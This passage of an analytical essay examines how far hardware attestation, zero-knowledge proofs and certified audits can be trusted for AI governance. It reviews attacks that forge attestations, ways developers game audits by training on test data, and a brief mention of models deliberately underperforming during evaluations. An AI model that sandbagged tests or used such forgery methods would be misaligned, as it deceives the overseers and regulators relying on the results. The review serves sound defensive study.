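Battering RAM, the work of a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with the signals on their way to memory and so reaches data that should be off limits. KU Leuven reports that the board cost less than 50 euros, worked on both Intel and AMD servers, and need not leave any trace. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only listens. It exploits the fact that these processors encrypt the same data in the same place the same way every time, so that an observer can gradually learn what the encrypted values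 stand for. The team recovered the key with which an Intel server signs its attestations. An attacker with that key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as the researchers put it in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). (SGX is one of Intel's trusted execution environments, and TDX is a newer one.)

WireTap worked only on an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the current type in *TEE.fail*, using second-hand parts that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They took a signing key from a machine that had Intel's highest trust rating, which let them sign any report they liked about code running without protection. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as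 their own, so that a chat program for a language model passed Nvidia's check while its workload ran unprotected. AI companies might want to use attestation for very similar claims.

Intel vouches for its processors much as a certificate authority vouches for websites, and a key from any one processor is enough to forge attestation reports. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security announcement, that physical attacks of this type remain outside what the product is meant to resist. AMD took the same position and plans no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on such hardware. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how current chips encrypt memory. Current machines will therefore remain vulnerable for as long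 as they are in use.

I think Intel's position is defensible for the customers it had in mind.

Physical attacks on this hardware pose little risk to a firm that rents a server from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or other tenants, because guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the motherboard. But many applications use this hardware to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine. An AI company that attests to tests on its own servers is the operator and has unlimited physical access to them, so the attestation is weakest against the party whose honesty is in question.

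Users of the hardware responded by restricting who could take part. According to the Ritual engineer's review of blockchain networks that had let anyone join with a valid attestation, every network that published a response either already had further controls or added them. Some now check that a machine sits in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. This moves trust to the cloud company, and the evidence of location is patchy. When the review appeared, a standard report from a protected machine in Google's cloud contained nothing signed by Google to show that the machine was there, so the reviewer could have run the same software in a basement and produced a report that looked identical. Intel has published a scheme for operators to sign for the processors they hold, but had not yet released the tools. Another project, Proof of Cloud, currently relies on human witnesses to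 confirm that a provider controls a particular machine.

A relying party can also spread the risk by having several independent operators run the same computation. One honest operator is then enough to expose a false result. But each additional operator that holds a secret could leak it, and few AI companies would want copies of their weights in other firms' data centres.

### Accepted proofs of false statements

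Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the chip maker, but they depend on a hash function to supply the random numbers that a live verifier would otherwise choose. This method is known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. A prover who could predict those numbers before committing to an answer could prepare a false claim to fit them.

The usual security argument treats the hash as a completely random function. A real hash function is a fixed, public program, so the argument covers only an idealised version of the system people run. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, calls such ideal models "bogus" and warns that they sometimes create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure.

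Cryptographers already knew of protocols for which the transform fails, but they had designed all of them to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a failure in a standard, widely studied protocol that was based on the GKR protocol and used in practice. Whichever hash function the designers choose, there is a program for which a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted. Roughly, this is possible because a program can compute a real hash function as part of its own work, which it could not do with a truly random one.

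Khovratovich and colleagues then showed that, for any program and any desired output, they can construct a second program that computes the same function but lets a prover get that output accepted whether or not it is correct. If an agency tried the second program on a thousand inputs and got the right answer every time, it would learn nothing about whether the program is rigged, because the two versions behave identically. Someone has to read the program's code or write the program independently. In AI governance, the program's author might well be the company whose claim is at issue.

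Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Schneier finds the paper exciting as theory but expects no real-world attacks from it, and calls the situations "still highly contrived". The most practical version of the attack requires a program tailored to the hash function. Other versions need either an extremely deep program or further assumptions that Khovratovich and colleagues consider reasonable.

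Proof systems for language models use closely related techniques. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and one of its core components is sumcheck, which GKR is also built on. Someone honestly translating a language model into equations has no reason to include a hidden hash computation, so the result alone doesn't give anyone a way to forge these proofs, but it does mean that a relying party should care who did the translation.

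### Flaws in deployed proof systems

Ordinary programming mistakes have caused far more trouble than deep theoretical ones. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) covers 141 vulnerabilities reported from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, which are short proofs that are quick to check. The reports come mostly from security audits, largely of blockchain projects.

| Layer | What it does | Flaws | Flaws that let false statements pass |
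|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | States the equations for a particular program | 99 | 94 |
| Frontend | Converts the program into the form the proof system needs | 6 | 2 |
| Backend | Produces and checks the proofs | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | Connects the proofs to the rest of the application | 13 | 11 |
| Total | | 141 | 124 |

Of the remaining 17 flaws, 14 caused problems with true statements, such as rejecting valid proofs, and three leaked secrets.

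In 95 of the 99 circuit flaws, the equations were too loose. Sometimes a programmer had mistranslated the program's logic into equations, and sometimes one component relied on another for a check that neither performed. A program can also compute a value correctly without any equation enforcing it. Honest runs then give the right answer, so ordinary tests pass, but a dishonest prover can substitute a different number.

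These counts show where auditors found flaws, which is not necessarily where the danger is greatest. Auditors have more circuits than backends to examine because every application needs its own circuit. But many applications share a backend, so a single backend flaw can affect all of them. Many of the reports also lack a working demonstration, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Still, 75 of the 107 audits that Chaliasos and colleagues examined reported flaws specific to SNARKs, so it would be unwise to assume that an unaudited system has none.

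Some of the flaws began with the designers of the proof systems. The Frozen Heart family arose because the original papers described the protocols incompletely and programmers filled the gaps insecurely. Other flaws are in the verifier. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes one on a live blockchain with a market value of about $60 million. The verifier used some of the prover's values without checking them, so an attacker could have created unlimited currency with proofs that passed verification.

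Some proof systems also need a setup stage, in which participants generate secret numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. The first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge protocol, in February 2026, exploited a mistake in this stage and took about $5,000 from a small service called Veil. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, traces the loss to a final setup step that Veil's developers had skipped. A lottery called Foom had made the same mistake, and friendly hackers removed roughly $1.4 million from it before malicious ones could. zkSecurity admits that this could have happened to a project it had audited, because audits often leave out deployment.

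### Bugs around verified code

One remedy is to have a computer check a proof that the code is correct. FlashProve's team did this for its protocol but not for all the code that runs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof, but the study found 16 bugs.

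The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none there. Of the 16 bugs it found elsewhere, eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. One system depended on a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One verification tool passed every program, even those that asserted a falsehood, because it did not detect the message that the prover had crashed.

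A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the verified systems were prototypes with far fewer features. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. They attribute this absence to redundancy, since a verified component fails only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it.

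The developers confirmed the problems and had fixed several by the time of publication, but they disagreed with the researchers that it was a bug for a specification to allow the system to carry out the same request twice. Further proof could not have settled this specification gap, because the two sides disagreed about what the system was supposed to do.

The study also suggests that a relying party with limited time should examine the parts that failed, which were typically only a few hundred lines of code. A set of tests aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

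### Who keeps the list of approved software

The fingerprint in a hardware report is only as useful as the list of approved fingerprints it is checked against, so it matters who keeps that list. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. A protected processor records fingerprints of the model, rubric, instructions and application, and signs them together with the score. The agency signs a list of approved fingerprints in advance and puts it in a public log.

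A rejected applicant could then ask an independent auditor to confirm that the approved rubric was applied to the file she submitted and that nobody altered the score afterwards. This is better than relying on the agency's word. But Bicakci points out that an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. If its officials approve a rubric that quietly favours old universities, every attestation will still be valid, because the processor did run the approved rubric. The public log stops the officials from backdating a change, but it shows only a fingerprint of the rubric, which doesn't reveal what the rubric rewards.

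Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator or a standards body, but leaves open how to set one up. The custodian would need permission to read the rubric and the expertise to judge it. The design also gives the funding decision to a human panel, which could overrule a bad score unless it takes the attestation as a reason to defer to the model.

Commercial services have a similar problem. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Google publishes the firmware for its protected machines and signs the fingerprints, but does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that a machine is running the firmware Google intended without knowing what that firmware does. Similarly, if an AI company decides for itself which updates still count as the approved model, each new version could get a valid attestation without anyone outside the company having looked at it.

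### Public faults and private assurances

Defenders of attestation can reply that all these faults are known because outsiders could examine the systems. Researchers identified which component failed and how, and often helped to repair it. For instance, after zkSecurity reported a serious flaw in a proof program on the Solana blockchain in 2025, the developers paused and disabled the affected parts. When a company only promises that it served the right model, outsiders have nothing comparable to examine and may need a leak to discover that the promise is false.

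This reply is persuasive for software. A relying party that kept its proofs can check them again after someone repairs the verifier, which it can't do with promises. Rechecking doesn't help if the equations were wrong, because the old proofs then cover the wrong computation. The reply is much weaker for hardware. Intel and AMD cannot patch the memory encryption on existing chips. A report signed with a stolen key also looks the same as a genuine one, so a discovered theft casts doubt on old reports that nobody can recheck.

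Faults that are open to inspection can also go unnoticed for a long time. Foom had offered a bounty of about $500,000 for finding mistakes since June 2025, but apparently no one noticed its missing setup step until the following February. Few AI attestations are likely to offer a reward that large.

Even so, an attestation that people can sometimes forge may be much better than a promise. In the earlier invented example, 200 unsafe models actually passed the test, and developers falsely reported passes for another 120. If developers forged attestations for a quarter of those 120, 230 unsafe models would get through, compared with 320 under self-reporting. The advantage would disappear only if forgery were almost as easy as lying.

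### How often relying parties are deceived

Studies of this kind cannot establish how often the flaws are exploited, because researchers count the flaws they find and nobody counts the attempts to exploit them. Most of the demonstrations also took place on test systems. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join one blockchain's test network, and the TEE.fail team attacked a copy of a service that was not in production.

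Known cases are a poor guide because successful deception can go unnoticed. The Battering RAM attack need not leave a trace, and zero-knowledge proofs hide the inputs that would reveal cheating. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone ever exploited a famous flaw in the currency Zcash that allowed counterfeiting. The theft from Veil was discovered where missing money was easy to see, but a forged safety test would leave no such visible loss. If the model later caused an accident, investigators who trusted the attestation would probably blame the test, and evaluators might replace a test that had worked.

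There are also reasons to expect forgery to be rare. A large AI company has far more to lose than an anonymous thief, and the Ritual engineer points out in the review that a physical attack inside a guarded data centre would involve several people, any of whom might talk. To estimate the rate, someone would have to inspect a random sample of attested machines and rerun a sample of attested tests, including some that nobody suspects.

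## AI research on valid proofs of weak claims

If nobody has stolen a key, rigged a program or left out an equation, every valid attestation is genuine, but its value still depends on what it attests to. In the earlier example with invented numbers, proof of a pass was only as informative as the test. AI researchers have built or attacked several systems that give valid proofs of weak claims, and have found fixes for some of them.

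### An audit inside secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to test a secret model on secret questions. The developer doesn't want to show anyone the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test. Both therefore hand their secrets to a trusted execution environment:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
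2. The protected machine starts from a published software image, creates a fresh pair of keys, and signs a report covering the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this report, encrypt the model and the test so that only this machine can read them, and send them in.
4. The machine computes fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test in a sealed-off area, and produces a single overall score.
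5. It signs the fingerprints and the score and publishes them in a public log.
6. Later, a customer sends a question to a protected machine that has loaded the model. If the model's fingerprint doesn't match the log, the machine shuts down. Otherwise the customer gets a reply, with a signature covering the model's fingerprint, the question, the reply and the score.

The customer can check that the hardware is genuine, that it runs the published software, and that the reply came from the model with this score, but not whether the test questions were good, because only the auditor and the regulator have seen them.

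Schnabl and colleagues assume that the hardware vendor, in their case Amazon, is honest, and they exclude attacks that only knock the service offline. The protocol as published does not protect against replayed messages or rule out customers extracting parts of the model through their questions. They count physical attackers as a threat and rely on memory encryption to stop them. This looks optimistic for the Intel and AMD versions the paper suggests, given the interposer attacks other teams announced later that year.

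Step 5 also contains a small discrepancy. In the paper's pseudocode, the machine signs the fingerprints of the model and the test but not the score, although the main text describes the attestation as covering all three. This is presumably a slip, but a programmer who followed the pseudocode literally would build a system in which anyone could put a different score next to a valid signature.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on three public benchmarks. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The team expects that newer graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

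*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that needed no special hardware. The developer ran a model on a public dataset, produced a zero-knowledge proof for each answer, and bundled the proofs with a fingerprint of the weights. A customer who later doubted a reply could demand a proof that the same weights produced it. This replaces trust in Amazon with trust in the mathematics and in a setup stage, but it was slow. Proving one token from a toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes, so a 500-question multiple-choice test would have taken 16 days if the proofs ran one after another.

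FlashProve has since exceeded those speeds. The more lasting difference between the two designs is who can see the questions. In the 2024 scheme everyone can, which lets outsiders judge whether the test is good but also lets the developer train on it.

### Test data that the developer has already seen

South and colleagues were aware that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and then serve that same model. It would pass every check and still be "fundamentally bad".

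*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be, using the example of an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor requires the company's model to be at least 95% accurate on a set of claims, which the company sees before it commits to a model. The company then builds training data that contains every audit claim with the correct decision, along with near copies of each claim that are altered very slightly in one respect and marked "deny". A decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on this data in the standard way gets every audit claim right and denies practically all others. The company followed the training procedure honestly, so it can prove that too.

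In experiments on public datasets covering topics such as income and credit, models passed audits with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The tasks had only two possible answers, so this is worse than guessing. It happened because the attackers had trained the models to be wrong on data outside the audit. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the attack, since an attacker can add copies of the audit data to the training data until the averages match. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so it is hard to say how large the accuracy gap would be for a language model.

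Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models. Three were open to this attack, and three more would be if people used them with public test data, as their papers suggest. The other three resisted it. The proofs in the six vulnerable schemes covered one fixed dataset, but the auditor wanted to know how the model would behave for people outside it. This doesn't mean that the cryptography in those schemes was faulty.

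The fix, as suggested earlier, is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. Luck and colleagues prove that a pass is then evidence about cases outside the test, and they calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 cases, and passes any model with at most 7% errors on them. A model whose true error rate is above 9% will pass less than once in 1,000 attempts, and one that meets the 5% target will fail equally rarely. With 40,000 cases, the auditor can lower the pass mark to 6% and rule out true error rates above 7% with the same confidence. But these are average error rates, so a model that fails disastrously on one case in a thousand could still pass.

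The repair also uses up test data, because the developer has to run the model on the auditor's cases to make the proof and so sees them. The auditor then needs new cases for the next audit. Secure hardware can avoid this by keeping the questions inside the machine and releasing only a score. The Attestable Audits prototype did not benefit from this because it used public benchmarks, which any developer could have trained on.

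Fairness audits have the same weakness. A common measure, demographic parity, compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. Luck and colleagues built models that decided at random for people in the audit data and by sex for everyone else. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions was close to 0 in the audit, but close to 1, the largest possible, on new data.

Several schemes avoid a fixed audit dataset. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes checks on the queries that clients actually send. A provider's chance of tampering with the record of those queries undetected falls exponentially as the auditor samples more of them. *FairProof* (2024) issues a separate certificate for each person's case, which took a little over a minute on a small credit dataset. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) calculates fairness from the model's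 parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in under six minutes. A company can't tailor its model to the test cases if there are none to see in advance. Someone still has to check that the aggregate figures describe the people the model will be used on.

### Who chooses what to test

Fresh data doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. South and colleagues describe an attested evaluation as "only as useful as the evaluation itself", giving the example of a face recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much better results on white and male faces. If the developer publishes a proof for every answer, outsiders can break the results down by group and find the difference. But published answers help competitors copy the model, so a developer may prefer to prove only the overall score, which leaves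 outsiders unable to find it. Attestable Audits also releases a single score. The secrecy that makes companies willing to take part limits what outsiders can learn.

A company may also be able to choose what it submits for inspection. If a regulator asks a bank to explain how its secret model decides on loans, the bank might supply a short list of rules that mostly give the same answers. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest company can search for rules that match its model closely but look much fairer. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. Their search found rules that agreed with the model on 91% of people but had a gap of only 6 points. On records of offenders in Florida, the rules had a racial gap of 8 points,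 compared with the model's 17, but agreed with the model on only 75% of people.

This work did not involve cryptography, but the bank could use a cryptographic proof to show that the rate of agreement and the size of the gap were both correct. The gap would still describe a set of rules that was not used to decide any loans.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such rules are hard to expose by trying them on other people or waiting until the bank updates its model, because the rules matched about as closely on people and models they weren't designed for. Explanations less than half as unfair as the model still agreed with it over 90% of the time on three of four datasets. As a partial remedy, they suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all the simple explanations that match a model about equally well. If the range is wide,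 a fair-looking explanation is poor evidence of a fair model.

The fairness proofs described above fix this problem more directly. They apply to the committed model itself, so a regulator who requires one doesn't need the stand-in.

### A safety filter that ran

Many developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) say that their agents run behind a guardrail, a filter that checks messages for harmful or false content, but users cannot confirm this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer puts an open-source guardrail into a trusted execution environment and loads the private agent behind it. For each reply, the hardware signs the fingerprint of the guardrail program along with a hash of the question and the reply.

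This worked well as a proof of execution. In simulated attacks, the check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the reply or the attestation. The agent and guardrail programs ran in protected hardware, while outside services ran the language models they call on. The protected hardware made filtering and replying 25% to 38% slower, which is probably acceptable for a chatbot.

Jin and colleagues also measured the filters' accuracy. In the table, precision is the share of the filter's verdicts of a given kind that were right, and recall is the share of actual cases of that kind that it found. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect filter would score 1.

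| Filter and verdict | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, "unsafe" | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3, "safe" | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki fact checker, "true" | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Loki fact checker, "false" | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Llama Guard missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and each of these could have reached a user with a valid proof that the filter had run. The proof still has some value, because without it a developer could switch the filter off and let through all 100. But it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch at least 54, because Llama Guard is open source and a malicious developer can experiment on a private copy until some wording gets past it.

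Llama Guard is a language model, so it was among the language models that ran outside the protected hardware. The attested program sent each item to an outside service and acted on the answer, so the user also had to trust that service to run the right model. Jin and colleagues point out that the code shows which services it calls, and leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services.

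They also warn developers not to advertise the system as "proof-of-safety", and advise users to insist on a best-practice guardrail. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's opinion of which guardrails qualify. That seems realistic, but it protects users only if someone in the community keeps testing the guardrails and the results reach those users.

### Training that never happened

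People might read too much into the technical fact about the guardrail, but it was true, whereas in an older scheme called proof-of-learning the technical fact itself could be false. Jia and colleagues proposed the scheme in 2021 so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. The developer saves copies of the model during training, together with the data used between one copy and the next. A verifier reruns some of the steps and checks that each leads to roughly the next saved copy, allowing for slight variation between machines. The designers gave up strict cryptographic guarantees so that the method would work for large models, and argued from experiments that faking a training history would take as much work as real training.

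The same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that forging a proof could take much less computation. An attacker who has the finished model can adjust data points until a training step on them seems to produce the next saved copy of the model. The resulting history passes the check although nobody trained the model that way. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the scheme's designers, found further weaknesses and concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed greater robustness as a task for future research.

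Another approach is to prove the training steps exactly, with a zero-knowledge proof. Confidential-DPproof does this for training that protects privacy by adding enough random noise to hide the influence of any single record. Luck and colleagues found that a developer can get around this protection with almost no skill by entering the same person's record many times. The proof that training followed the correct procedure remains valid, even though the noise is only enough to hide one copy and not all of them together.

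Fresh test data cannot fix this, because the developer supplies the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, so that the developer couldn't use duplicates, but they leave the design and its security proof to later work. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) surveyed the field in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and found that most research concerns proofs of a model's outputs, and that few researchers have worked on training or data preparation.

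### The specification gap

In each of these cases, the formal property was easier to satisfy than the thing people cared about. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) discusses this problem in general terms. The paper proposes that before anyone accepts an important action by an AI agent, the agent should attach a proof that the action complies with an agreed policy. The policy becomes a formula whose value is zero if the action complies and positive if it doesn't. A condition such as a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

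Suppose that an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount a equals the amount p on the purchase order and the supplier's number s is either 4 or 7. The formula is

(a − p)² + (s − 4)²(s − 7)².

For a $900 invoice from supplier 7 on a $900 order, the value is 0, and the agent can produce a certificate. If the invoice comes from supplier 5, the value is 4 and the agent can't. If supplier 7 invoices for goods it never delivered, the value is still 0, so the agent can produce a certificate.

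Gabbay explicitly states that a certificate proves only that the action satisfies the formal policy, assuming the proof system is sound. The policy may still be unwise, and the software that translated it into equations may have bugs. The specification gap is the difference between the formal policy and the safety, legal or ethical requirements it should reflect. Gabbay writes that this gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone" and leaves it to governance and risk management.

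The gap between what the certificate proves and whether the payment is proper can sometimes be narrowed. The company could add a condition that the warehouse has recorded the delivery. The certificate then depends on whether a warehouse worker's record is true, which is a narrower question and easier to check than whether the payment is proper. Writing the policy as a formula helps because a critic can point to the missing condition, which is harder to do with a promise to pay invoices responsibly.

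How much of correctness a policy can capture depends on the subject. Accountants have spent centuries working out what makes a payment proper, and much of the answer fits into rules. Nobody has comparable rules for whether a model gives safe medical advice. Gabbay's slogan is that people should trust an action because it carries checkable evidence of correctness, whatever its origin. That is close to right for an invoice, but for medical advice "correctness" would mean whatever part of good medicine the policy's writer could express as a formula.

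### From the audited model to the one in use

Even a good test of the right property may have been run on a different model from the one people use. Amazon's protected machines had too little memory for the full Llama model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version that stores its weights less precisely. Their protocol lets a developer serve customers the full model, with an attestation that the tested version is a compressed copy of it.

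That attestation proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Of 500 replies, 12 and 13 were toxic (2.4% and 2.6%). Those counts are too small to rule out a difference that would matter across millions of conversations.

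Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, because a model may respond differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations as one problem with current audits. Keeping the questions secret probably helps a little, but a model might still recognise a test by its style.

The developer might also switch models after the audit. Proving every reply took far too much computation for South and colleagues, so they suggested that customers challenge replies at random afterwards. If customers challenge 1% of replies and the developer has used a cheaper model for 300 of them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of those 300 is challenged. The developer can still meet the challenge if the approved model would have given the same answer, but then the customer has lost little.

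The guarantee that Luck and colleagues prove applies only to cases like those the auditor sampled. If an insurer passes an audit on claims from city drivers and then starts selling policies to farmers, the proof remains valid but provides very little evidence about farmers' claims.

### Questions that an attestation can settle

For some claims, the relying party only wants to know the formal property. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a crash involving a self-driving car, after which a court may need to establish which model was driving and whether it was the one that passed the audit. If the car kept attested records, the court could answer both questions by comparing two fingerprints, without needing an expert to interpret the result.

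South and colleagues suggest that a developer with a private benchmark could publish its fingerprint and later prove that this year's model and last year's were tested on the same questions. An auditor can confirm that nobody has altered a log since March by comparing its fingerprint with one published in March. Dated commitments can also show that a developer finalized its model before the auditor drew the test cases, which the repair for forged training data requires.

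These claims are about whether two files are identical or which existed first. They don't depend on anything outside the computer, such as how sick a patient is or whether a borrower will repay, so they leave little room for a specification gap. But even a trivial correction to a single weight changes the fingerprint, and the old audit result no longer applies.

Attestations are also useful where nobody is cheating. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system would catch a developer who accidentally mixed up two sets of audit results or deployed the wrong version of a model. Nobody has a motive to forge an attestation to protect a mistake they don't know about, so even hardware that a determined attacker could break would be good enough for this purpose.

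## Experiments on how people read verification marks

Someone who sees an online photograph with an icon showing that its history has been signed could take the icon to mean that the picture shows the truth. Several research teams have tested for this mistake by showing people various marks and asking what they believe. Most participants were members of the public, and most of the marks were mock-ups with no cryptography behind them. The experiments therefore measure how people interpret a mark, which need not depend on how secure it is.

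### Provenance labels in a social media feed

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, built an imitation of Twitter and recruited 595 people in the United States and Britain to use it. Each participant rated nine posts, seven with images and two with videos, and then rated them again with provenance information attached. Participants used five-point scales to rate how far they trusted the image or video to give reliable information and how far they agreed with a claim, for example that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano.

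In the second round, participants could click an icon to open a C2PA-style panel that listed who had signed the file and how they had edited it. About half of the participants saw only normal icons. The others also saw some icons that indicated a problem. "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the file with software that does not update the signed history, which is often innocent. "Invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the history. The researchers left these words unexplained because platforms rarely explain new labels.

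The table gives the average change in the ratings between the two rounds.

| Icon | True claims: trust | True claims: agreement | False claims: trust | False claims: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no problem icons in the feed | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, with problem icons in the feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

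When posts with true claims carried an "invalid" icon, their ratings fell by more than a full point on both scales. Rating the same posts twice does not explain the drop, because for one honest news article, trust fell by 1.13 points more among people who saw an invalid icon than among people who saw a normal one.

Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content, and participants' comments support this. One liked "the color change that indicated there could be a problem with the image", although the colour indicated a problem with the record. Another wanted the designers to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Yet on average participants rated their understanding of the labels at 4.1 out of 5.

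Some of the lost trust seems reasonable, though, and isn't necessarily a sign of confusion, because tampering with a file's history is suspicious. The "incomplete" icon is better evidence of confusion. It reduced trust in an honest news article by about half a point compared with a normal icon, even though using older editing software is little reason to doubt anyone's honesty.

The opposite mistake, believing something false because its mark is valid, matters more for the concern about substitution. The table shows that agreement with false claims fell even when the icon was normal, but this offers only limited reassurance. Two of the four posts with false claims were composites, and their signed histories showed the separate pictures that someone had combined, so readers who opened the panel could see the deception.

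A signed history gives no such help when a genuine picture has a false caption. The meteor photograph, for example, was genuine, but the meteor had come down about 10 kilometres from the volcano. In Feng and colleagues' results for non-composite posts about lifestyle topics, all of which had normal icons, agreement with the posts' claims rose by 0.21 points, but on average the ratings came no closer to the truth. This suggests that the normal icon made false claims more believable by about as much as true ones. The category contained only two posts, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with people reading a valid history as support for the caption.

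### Provenance labels on news articles

The results of a much larger experiment favour labels. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway phone-style previews of news articles. Each person saw three articles from an outlet the public trusts highly and three from one it trusts less. The British outlets were BBC News and The Sun.

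Each set of articles had either no label, a Content Credentials logo, the logo with source details such as the date and place of the photograph, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits followed. The table shows how much each label raised ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no label.

| Label | Transparency of the image | Credibility of the image | Trust in the outlet |
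|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source details | 1.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full details | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The logo alone had about a quarter of the full label's effect on trust in the outlet and about a ninth of its effect on the credibility of the image. In the United States, the logo alone did not raise trust in the outlets at all. It should have had most of the full label's effect if people treated the mark as a seal of approval and looked no further. Participants were evidently reading the labels and responding to their contents, which is a point in favour of the public's judgement.

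The extra trust may not have been warranted. Participants saw static pictures of labels, so they could not check a signature or follow a link. Trattner and colleagues took most of the details from the outlets and the original image providers, but wrote some themselves where information was missing. They could not establish the images' real editing history, so they used the same placeholder text in every edit section, which was a sensible way to keep the experiment uniform. Participants trusted the most detailed label most, even though part of its detail described no real history.

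The rise in transparency was close to automatic, because participants rated how clear it was who had made the image, when, and with what edits, and the fuller labels gave that information. The rise in credibility is harder to justify. Participants rated whether the outlet's images were accurate, fair and unbiased, but a photographer's name and a date are only some evidence of where a picture came from and very little evidence of fairness. The trust question covered information from the outlet in general, and the origin of a stock photograph has almost no bearing on how carefully The Sun reports the economy.

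The one decent argument for the extra trust is that an outlet that publishes checkable details about its pictures makes it easier for others to catch it lying, which O'Neill would count as evidence of trustworthiness. A reader could reasonably give the outlet some credit for that without checking the details personally, as long as somebody else could. Real C2PA signatures can be checked, but a reader who reasoned this way would also credit a fraudulent outlet that printed a convincing panel with no signature behind it.

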